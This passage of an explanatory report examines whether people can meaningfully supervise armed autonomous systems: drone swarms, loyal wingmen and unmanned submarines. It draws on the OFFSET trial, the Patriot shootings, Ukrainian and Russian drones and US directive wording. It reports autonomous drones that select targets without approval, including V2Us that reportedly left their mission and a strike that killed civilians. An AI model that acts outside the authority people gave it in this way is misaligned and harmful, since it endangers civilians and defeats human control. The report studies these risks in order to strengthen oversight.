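A much larger trial seems to show the opposite. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms for fighting in cities, and held its final field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On the main days of data collection, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed 81 to 93 real air and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander mostly assigned tasks, such as surveying a building, to groups of robots, and software could choose which robots to send.

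Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The average is low, but overload would matter a great deal if it came when several robots were ready to attack at once.

The trial is good evidence that one trained person can move a hundred robots around a town, but very weak evidence that the person could judge a hundred attacks. The two commanders had helped develop the system, and other staff changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, using an average from a model of a different task. Most importantly, the "enemies" and "civilians" were printed tags that software identified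 from a table, so the commanders never had to judge whether a person was a fighter.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles with its system.

The number of drones may also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. They tended to report a higher workload after a small drop in the number of drones than if the number had been the same all along. Jumps of eight or more drones made them less accurate.

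This was an online task with no weapons and few participants, so it can't provide a safe number for military use. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because the number depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. But the result is a reason to be careful when handing over drones in combat, since a controller who suddenly receives eight more may make mistakes they would have avoided if the drones had arrived two at a time.

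### When people trust the machine's list

An operator with enough time to decide may still approve a bad target because the software recommended it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, ran two experiments on simulated drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. According to the Houston Herald, participants consistently trusted AI advice too much, even after seeing images of civilians and of the devastation a strike can cause.

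Military training may help supervisors avoid trusting an AI when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared automation bias and algorithm aversion in cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and in the general public. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust the AI when it was wrong and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. It suggests that the academy's recent focus on AI worked. That is plausible, but cadets also differ from the public in age, education and selection, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. The cadets also weren't tired or under fire, as supervisors in combat might be.

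Fatigue could matter a lot on a long watch. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that pointed out possible underwater threats. The software did not improve detection when people were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

Other evidence suggests that people trust machines too little. A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. In an experiment the researcher ran with two colleagues, participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an abstract, apparently from the same project, according to which trust varies with the person, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen.

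The Carnegie experiment measured whether people preferred a human source, while the West Point study measured whether they caught an AI's mistakes. Their findings are compatible because someone can trust an officer more than a program and still miss the program's errors. The second measure matters more for doctrine because an operator who approves drone attacks may not have a human source. Armed forces could measure how well operators catch errors by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the operators approve.

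### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, is the standard real-world example of supervision in name only. In the first incident, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members.

The British inquiry report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), states that the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, got no reply and fired.

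The inquiry identified several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
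- Its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But they had followed their rules of engagement. The American investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

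Commanders then added a safeguard, but *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how it failed. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and later studied the shootings for the Army. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before it fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

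An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The incident also shows that an extra approval step can be dangerous if the person taking it doesn't know what mode the machine is in. A wingman drone would create the same risk if its software could treat "engage" as either an order to prepare or an order to fire.

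The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. These procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles in 30 days of war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 4,500, it would have made about as many false detections as there were real missiles. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between air defence units, and it recommended more operator oversight and control. An Army briefing in July 2003 had already advised crews to operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

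The fan-out formula would not have predicted these shootings, because they did not happen through operators having too many machines to supervise. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley believes people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that officials may claim to have human control when all they have is "a warm body" at the console. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made their training much longer. Besides a limit on the number of drones per person, operators therefore need practice with false alarms and enough time to act on their doubts.

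### Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. Trevithick reports that Cropsey was speaking generally but then applied the concern to collaborative combat aircraft, saying the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data" once it connects all the aircraft's sensors.

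The Air Force has not made clear how many of these drones one person will control. Past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. With 15 seconds of interaction and 15 of waiting, the formula requires three drones to manage alone for one minute each, and eight drones for three and a half minutes each. If the pilot could spare only half their attention, the figure for eight drones would rise to seven and a half minutes. That might be realistic on the way to a patrol area, but it seems optimistic in a dogfight. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a drone's list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly labelled as a threat.

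The usual reply is that better interfaces shorten the time an operator spends on each machine (interaction time) and more autonomy lengthens the time it can be left alone (neglect time). Cropsey largely agrees, and wants controls as intuitive as a phone's. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military operations, argues that software has to do much of the work because one person can't continuously choose routes, prevent collisions and repair radio links for every aircraft in a team. It cites a DARPA programme called CODE, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

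The reply is right about flying, and OFFSET supports it. But more autonomy does not always save attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs instructions in formal logic, which take so long to write that the operator gains nothing. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental load can also encourage people to leave their judgment to the machine. Jamming could cause many drones to need help at once. Army officials raised this problem with a NASA-sponsored group studying how few people can safely oversee many aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026).

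Better interfaces help least with decisions to attack. They can save the seconds an operator spends finding the right image or comparing two sensors. But the operator still needs time to judge whether the target is hostile and who else is nearby, and software can remove that time only by taking over part of the judgment. Limiting how many requests to fire one person may receive in a given time would therefore make more sense than limiting only the number of drones, because eight wingman drones that scout and jam could need less of a pilot's judgment than two that repeatedly need permission to fire.

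## Drone swarms: approving targets for a group

Armed forces want swarms so that one person can direct many drones. This makes it hard to limit the number of targeting decisions that person faces, so each approval has to cover more. How much more depends on how the drones divide the work and how precisely the person has described what they may attack.

Suppose a brigade sends 20 drones against an air defence battery parked in a wood near a village. The battery has a radar, a command vehicle and four missile launchers. Four of the drones are scouts, four carry jammers and twelve carry explosives.

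### How a swarm divides its work

People use "swarm" to mean several different things. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian defence site, reserves the word for groups that exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour together. A hundred drones flying programmed routes are only a large salvo. Drones that follow a synchronised plan without communicating may also look like a swarm from the ground, but people made all the decisions before launch.

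The simplest way to coordinate a real swarm is central control, where one computer gives every drone its route and task. Ukraine uses a system like this to deliver cargo. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies them by hand only in the final minutes.

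With layered leaders, the operator commands a few drones that each direct others. In the battery case, each scout could lead one jammer and three attackers. In 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a version in which a large combat drone called Grom would manage up to ten smaller drones, which could pass tasks and leadership to one another. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found no public evidence that anyone has fielded it.

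The drones can also divide the work among themselves by bidding. When a scout reports that it has found the radar, each attacker calculates a bid, for instance the flight time it would need for the attack. If three drones bid 40, 55 and 90 seconds, the one that bid 40 attacks. If it disappears, the others bid again.

Drones can vote too, usually on what they are looking at. If five drones each identify a launcher correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 99 percent of the time. But if they all run the same software, one decoy can cause all five to make the same mistake.

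| Coordination | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop | When drones are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The whole plan, while the link works | Any drone still in contact | The computer reassigns their tasks, but if it is lost itself, the drones have only their last orders |
| Layered leaders | What the leaders report | A whole team, through its leader | A lost leader strands its team unless another drone takes over |
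| Bidding and voting | The result, perhaps after the drones have acted on it | Only the drones that a stop order reaches | The others take over the work without being asked |

The arrangement that best withstands losses is therefore also the hardest to stop. Jamming can make stopping it harder still by cutting communication between two halves of the swarm. Each half may then treat the other as destroyed and take over all its targets, and an order to stop may reach only one half.

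### What a person can approve

The brigade's commander could approve the attack on the battery in at least four ways.

| What the person approves | Order to the swarm | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | Attack this launcher (and five similar orders) | Which drone attacks, when and by what route |
| A specific group | Attack this battery | Also, which vehicles belong to it |
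| A type of target in an area | Attack any radar or launcher of this model inside the box before 06:00 | Also, how many targets there are and where |
| The mission | Keep the air defences silent until our aircraft have passed | Also, what counts as a target |

If the commander approves each target, a person has looked at all six vehicles. At 20 seconds each, this takes two minutes, which is feasible if the vehicles don't move and the link stays connected.

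An operator can approve the battery as a group with one decision, and United States policy still treats the operator as having selected the targets. But launchers can drive off as easily as Tan's tanks could scatter, and the software may then have to decide whether a launcher on a road three kilometres away is one of the four the operator approved.

When the commander approves a type of target, nobody needs to have seen any of the vehicles. The approval covers a second battery that arrives at 05:30 and anything else the software takes for a launcher. If 400 lorries pass through the box while it is open and the software mistakes one in 200 for a launcher, it will wrongly identify about two. The commander's main decision is how large to make the box and how long to leave it open, because these determine how many lorries the software has to classify. Under American policy, approving a type of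 target makes the swarm an autonomous weapon, which would normally need the senior review.

Approving only a mission leaves the most decisions to the software. It might work out that the battery gets its warnings through a mobile phone mast in the village and attack the mast. The attack could be lawful, depending on what the mast contributes to the fighting and how losing it would affect the villagers, but no person would have considered either. In their CSIS article, Bondar and Mande describe drones that could take a goal and work out everything else, but they write that no one has fielded such a system.

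One swarm can use several of these approvals at once. The scouts could search under mission approval and the jammers could act against any radar of a listed type, while a person would have to approve each attacker's target. Searching and jamming are much of the swarm's work, so this would keep most of its benefit. A mistake in either is also less likely to kill someone than a mistake in an attack.

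### Behaviour that emerges from the group

A swarm is harder to predict than a single drone because simple rules for each member can produce complicated group behaviour. A queue is a crude example. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can attack in a salvo in which the first missile takes the most important target, the second takes the next and so on. The article describes a similar queue in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. If a V2U sees the drone ahead miss, it takes over that target. But if it only loses sight of the drone ahead, it may move up out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

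Suppose six of the drones sent against the battery use this rule. Smoke hides the first drone from the second, so the second treats the first as failed and turns towards the radar. The third then takes the second's target, and each drone behind it moves up by one. Two drones hit the radar and the last launcher survives, though every drone followed its instructions. If the rules also let a drone search nearby when it has no target left, smoke over the wood could indirectly send one towards the village.

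Testing each drone separately would not reveal this. Testing the whole swarm is difficult because there are so many situations to cover. If the battery shoots down five of the 20 drones, there are 15,504 possible sets of losses, even without counting when and where each drone fell. Engineers can simulate many of these situations, but the simulation will include only the jamming, smoke and decoys they thought of.

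The brigade can partly make up for this by setting fixed limits. If no drone may leave the box, fire after 06:00 or attack anything off the list, the swarm cannot either, however its members affect one another. Each drone can check these limits without contacting the others.

Limits on the group's combined effect are harder to enforce. Three explosions might each be acceptable but together start a fire that spreads to the village. The drones would need to keep a shared count, which jamming could interrupt. A safer method is to divide the allowance among the drones before launch, so that each may attack only certain vehicles and no other drone can use its share if it is lost. The swarm would then be less able to make up for lost drones, though that ability is one of the main reasons to use a swarm.

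### One strike in Ukraine, and the software around it

In most drone strikes in Ukraine, a single small drone still needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and the commander who approves the attack. Ukraine wants swarms partly to reduce the number of people needed.

Much of the coordination happens in Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. CSIS traces it to a digital map that volunteers began in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It grew to meet soldiers' needs, adding tools for identifying friendly forces, sending messages, and streaming video with AI analysis. It also receives civilian reports through a chatbot. Russia is building a counterpart called Svod, and its drone units already use software called Glaz/Groza.

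Hundreds of separately piloted drones can look like a coordinated force when their units use Delta, but they are not a swarm, because the coordination is mostly between people. Delta shows each unit where other units' drones are and what they have found, and the unit's own commander decides what to attack.

The most common use of AI on board a drone is guidance in the last stretch of flight. With Russia's cheap Molniya drones, the operator picks a target and locks on, and software then follows the object in the camera image and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming breaks the link to the operator. The software follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a bus, according to CSIS, so the operator alone chooses the target. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have some basic AI of this kind, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

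This guidance largely preserves the operator's approval, but the operator can't withdraw it once the link fails. If a civilian car stops beside the target two seconds later, nobody can call the drone off.

### Small groups with a person choosing the targets

Ukraine has used small, coordinated groups of drones in combat. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower.

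The best-known maker is Swarmer. In one reported mission, an operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. The Straits Times puts the company's first success in September, apparently of 2025, but Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, puts the first combat use in April 2024. The company has tested up to 25 drones together.

It is less clear how much these drones decide. Militarnyi writes that Swarmer's software can assign scouting and strike roles, react to losses and coordinate parts of an attack without a separate command for every decision. Fink told the AFP news agency that people either fly the attack themselves or select the targets, and that he does not trust the technology to judge whether a target is relevant (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the drones divide up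 the roles and a person chooses the targets. That would be the first or second kind of approval in the battery case.

Ukrainian officials are more cautious about drone swarms than some headlines suggest. In May 2026 the director of Ukraine's defence AI centre said swarms were in a test phase, and a deputy commander of the armed forces expected large-scale use only in the coming years. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drones more autonomous, called swarms "completely overrated". He sells a rival approach to autonomy, but his doubts are consistent with the small numbers.

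Ukraine has also tested weapons that go further than Fink would. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous AI system in occupied Crimea, according to the Ukrainian news report *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* from Цензор.НЕТ. He said the system attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Outsiders would struggle to check this in occupied territory, and he did not say that the drones worked as a group.

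### The V2U and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's V2U is the strongest known case of a drone in this war that selects its own targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The wreckage supports this. According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Without one, nobody can approve the drone's target or stop it after launch.

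The evidence that V2Us coordinate is weaker. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says the groups have two to about six drones. It bases its claim of a "swarm capability" on the accounts of one specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, and notes that military intelligence did not address the question. The Straits Times presents the coloured wings as the basis of the queue. CSIS infers from photographs that the drones may recognise one another by their markings, but says it can't confirm this.

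CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. If the account is right, the drones attacked a target outside the only mission anyone had approved. But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

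Investigators have learned more about a single drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officers and specialists told the New York Times that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that software then chose what to hit. The drone was probably aiming for propane tanks, but it hit the wall of a nearby building. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* relayed the newspaper's report.

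Specialists who read an unencrypted computer module from the drones say its code showed that engineers had trained the software to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks. The drones also had no antennas for remote control, but that alone proves little, because a drone on a programmed route does not need one either.

This approval covered a type of target within a very small area. The software still picked the object, and keeping the area small did not protect the people inside it. The analyst Rob Lee, in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), says that automatic target recognition in Russian drones still makes a significant number of errors.

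### Many drones at once

Russia's largest drone attacks are mostly salvoes, though they are often called swarms. Hundreds of Shahed-type drones, which Russia calls Geran, fly at Ukrainian cities along assigned routes, together with decoys that use up the defenders' ammunition. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of these drones allocate targets among themselves or reorganise an attack in flight.

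According to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, an article in the Russian defence ministry's own journal describes groups of 20 to 30 Gerans that divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves. The article says they overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 percent in February 2026. Even if that figure is accurate, it is evidence of how many drones arrived at once, and a well-timed salvo without shared roles could produce the same overload.

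*Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia connects some of its long-range drones through mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another, to make precise strikes on Kyiv. Many kinds of swarm need such a network, but it can also let a distant operator see through a drone's camera and steer it, which would mean more human control over each drone. Russian developers have also tried to build an autonomous swarm of strike drones, though the evidence doesn't show that they succeeded. *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified a group of them who had used its model Claude to write the software.

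In Operation Spiderweb, its most famous mass drone attack, Ukraine used 117 small drones hidden deep inside Russia to strike bomber bases on 1 June 2025. The operation took 18 months to prepare. It was not a swarm attack either, because people planned the coordination in advance instead of leaving it to the drones.

The claim that Israel used the first combat swarm, in Gaza in 2021, calls for the same caution. The Straits Times writes that Israeli forces used it to track down Hamas groups firing rockets, but that it is unclear how the drones communicated. They may have divided the search among themselves, or one computer may have directed them all. In either case, the account does not establish whether the drones chose whom to attack or who approved the strikes that followed.

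### What the United States and Britain have published

The Pentagon has published far more about who will buy and organise its swarms than about how anyone will command them. In late 2025, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) succeeded Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to build drones in much larger numbers. DAWG started with $225 million, and the Trump administration then requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon was merging DAWG into a new task force under Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

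The task force is supposed to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead the command, but Congress still has to approve it. Hegseth also promised new career paths for people who operate autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials preparing the command have set deadlines.

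None of these announcements specifies what a swarm's commander must see or approve. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closest, but NDTV reports that it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI without supplying them. An American officer planning the attack on the battery would therefore have to rely on Directive 3000.09 and the rules of engagement, which do not distinguish between a swarm and a single weapon.

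British forces have used a simple form of coordination since they introduced the Brimstone missile, but they do not appear to have published rules for approving a swarm's targets. Their general standard of "appropriate human oversight" would apply, but it gives a commander little help in deciding whether to approve six vehicles or an area marked on a map.

### Control before and after the attack

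A person who can't judge everything a swarm does during an attack may still be able to control it at other times. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues that meaningful human control over a swarm has to be spread across "design, training, deployment and review". A person need not direct every movement, but people and institutions must control the mission's purpose and boundaries, the morally important classifications and the review afterwards.

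Longo divides this work among four roles. In the battery case, engineers would have to make the display show how uncertain each match is. The commander would set the purpose, the box and the acceptable risk. The operator would interpret the swarm's reports and decide when to intervene. The brigade's parent organisation would train them all and examine what happened.

The swarm's behaviour must also respond to the facts and reasons that matter to the people responsible, and at least one of those people must understand what the swarm can do. A swarm that recognised launchers perfectly would fail the first condition if it attacked after the battery's crew came out to surrender.

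One objection is that dividing control among everyone involved may leave no one with enough of it. Longo shares this concern and warns that people tend to blame the operator, who is closest to the machine, for failures that began elsewhere. The proposed remedy is to write down beforehand who is responsible for what.

Longo writes mainly about disaster response, where a swarm that overlooks a survivor can sometimes search again, whereas an armed swarm can't undo a strike on the wrong lorry. Review can improve the next mission, but the people in that lorry depend on what the engineers and the commander decided before launch and on whether the operator can still stop the attack. Broader approvals therefore require more of the checking to be done before the drones take off.

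## Unmanned submarines: acting without a radio link

An unmanned submarine loses its radio link when it dives, whereas a drone swarm keeps its link unless an enemy jams it. The submarine's operators can still reach it, but only by methods that are slow, short-ranged or likely to reveal where it is. They therefore have to make most decisions about using force before it leaves port.

### What gets through seawater

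Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. The frequencies that carry video from an aerial drone barely penetrate it. Very low frequency radio, at 3 to 30 kilohertz, reaches a depth of about 20 metres, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021), but it can carry only slow text. Navies use it to send orders to crewed submarines. The transmitters need enormous antennas on land, so a submarine can't reply the same way.

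| Link | Reach | Capacity | What an operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency radio | About 20 m below the surface | Slow text, one way | Recall the vehicle or change its orders |
| Blue-green light | Up to about 100 m in clear water | Up to 10 megabits per second | Exchange data with a vehicle close by |
| Sound | Tens of kilometres | Roughly 1 to 10 kilobits per second | Exchange short messages |
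| Radio or satellite, from the surface | Far beyond the horizon by satellite | Enough for images | Receive a full report and approve a target |

Estimates of how much data sound can carry underwater vary. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives about 10 kilobits per second over distances of 5 to 100 km, while *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (2022) gives 0.6 to 3 kilobits per second over 28 to 120 km.

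Suppose an unmanned submarine needs a friendly ship 30 km away to approve an attack. At 3 kilobits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image would take about 44 minutes to send. A 100-byte text would take less than a second to send, but sound travels through water at about 1.5 km per second (*Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN*, 2026), so the text would take another 20 seconds to arrive. The reply would also take 20 seconds. In those 40 seconds, a target moving at 20 knots would cover about 400 metres.

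A person could therefore approve the attack, but would mostly be approving the software's conclusion. A text message has room to state that a contact matches a listed frigate, but not to include enough evidence for anyone to check the match.

A submerged vehicle's sensors may provide poor evidence. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) explains that murky water limits cameras and that sonar data are sparse and noisy. It concludes that the vehicle has to plan its route and steer without real-time help from an operator. This is a good argument for autonomous navigation, but it does not show that the vehicle should also choose what to attack.

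### Why a report can give the vehicle away

To send a full report, the vehicle has to raise an antenna above the water. Radar or a camera may detect the antenna, and receivers can locate the transmission. Enemy hydrophones can also pick up sound signals sent from below the surface.

Engineers can make an acoustic message harder to detect. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) describes spreading the signal over a wide band so that it resembles background noise, and limiting its power so that an eavesdropper receives mostly noise. Spreading the signal generally reduces the data rate and limiting its power generally reduces the range, both of which are already limited underwater. Alternatively, a moored buoy could stay hidden until it rises to relay a message, but the vehicle would have to be near it.

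How often a vehicle reports therefore affects human control as well as stealth. A survey vehicle off a friendly coast can surface every few hours, but one waiting outside an enemy naval base might stay down for weeks, and its commander's information about what it is doing would become steadily less reliable.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is permission to attack later, under stated conditions, without asking again. The captain of a crewed submarine can have it too, but an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to notice that an order no longer makes sense.

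Suppose a navy sends an unmanned submarine to wait off an enemy base for 14 days, with authority to attack one class of frigate within a set area. On day 3 the two governments agree to a ceasefire. If the submarine reports daily, its commander can withdraw the authority within a day. If it first reports on day 7, it could attack a frigate and restart the war during the four days before that, and if it never reports, the risk lasts for the remaining 11 days of the mission.

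The commander could make the authority lapse after 48 hours unless someone renews it. Silence would then count as a refusal, as it did on the invented card for the port drone. But the enemy could disarm the vehicle by keeping enough patrol boats nearby to stop it from surfacing.

A renewal sent by very low frequency radio would partly solve this, because the vehicle could receive it without transmitting. The vehicle would still have to come near the surface or trail an antenna, and the commander wouldn't know whether the message had arrived. A renewal is therefore safer than a recall, because a vehicle that misses the message loses permission to fire instead of staying armed. The broadcast would let people decide whether the mission should continue, but not whether a particular contact is a lawful target.

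A submerged vehicle could hardly meet the Coons-Reed bill's demand for consistent monitoring, so the US Navy would need the exemption in that bill.

### Four responses to a lost link

Unmanned submarines routinely lose their radio link, whereas for an aircraft or a ground robot a lost link is usually a fault or a sign of jamming. A submarine's orders should therefore specify how long it will normally be out of contact and what to do when a planned contact fails. The main options for responding to a lost link are the same for every type of machine.

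| Response | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A loyal wingman with enough fuel and an agreed route home | Friendly air defences may mistake it for an enemy, or an enemy may follow it |
| Wait | A submarine resting on the seabed, or a ground robot that can stop under cover | An aircraft runs out of fuel, and an enemy may capture a stationary robot |
| Move to regain contact and ask | A submarine that can surface, or a drone that can climb above a hill | The machine exposes itself |
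| Continue within earlier orders | Surveying, jamming, or attacking a target that people have already chosen | The orders may be out of date |

Commanders can set separate responses to a lost link for movement and weapons. A wingman could stay in formation but lose permission to fire. A ground robot could stop and make its gun safe. A swarm needs a common rule and preferably a common deadline. Otherwise, half the drones might return home while the rest continued and took over the targets of those that left.

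The enemy will try to exploit whichever rule the commander sets for a lost link. If the machine always returns home, the enemy can easily turn it back by jamming. Jamming a machine that always continues stops its own side from calling off a mistaken attack. Continuing is much easier to justify when a person has chosen the individual target and the target is unlikely to move or change its character.

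### The sentence missing from the 2023 directive

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A submarine sent to sink a particular ship could still do so after losing contact, but it could not choose a second ship by itself.

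The sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's 2023 text, which mentions "communications degradation" only as a possible cause of failure. The newer text does limit the area of an attack, whereas the old one limited only its duration. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

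The department does not appear to have publicly explained why it dropped the sentence. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. At a briefing that Human Rights Watch (2023) attended, another official explained different edits, saying the department had removed the word "control" from one passage for "technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Scharre discusses the paragraph that replaced the old rule, but comments only on the new wording, which requires review of any weapon with an autonomous mode.

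That new wording may be the reason. The 2012 sentence was one of the conditions for avoiding the senior review, not an absolute ban. Three senior officials could still approve the development of a weapon that started choosing its own targets when the link failed. Under the 2023 text, a weapon designed to do this would have an autonomous mode and would also need approval, unless another exemption covered it.

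Still, the two versions treat accidental behaviour differently. The 2012 rule required a design that prevented the weapon from selecting new targets after a lost link, whether or not that behaviour was intended. The 2023 exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended to function", and leaves accidents to the general duty to minimise failures. Engineers no longer have a clear requirement they can test against, and the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would be a good opportunity to restore it.

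A vehicle that is out of contact should not qualify for the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, because no supervisor can stop it.

### Laying mines

Laying mines is probably the easiest armed task to give a vehicle out of contact, because people choose the positions beforehand and the vehicle doesn't have to recognise a ship. The main risk during the mission is navigation error. Satellite positioning doesn't work under water, and the vehicle's own estimate of its position drifts. If the error grows by 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be 1 km off after 200 km. That could put a mine in neutral waters, or in a channel that the navy meant to leave open.

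Once armed, a mine may wait for months and then attack without anyone's approval. It would fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but both versions of Directive 3000.09 exclude mines, which fall under much older rules.

The U.S. State Department has published the text of the 1907 Hague Convention VIII, whose first article forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
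- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing.

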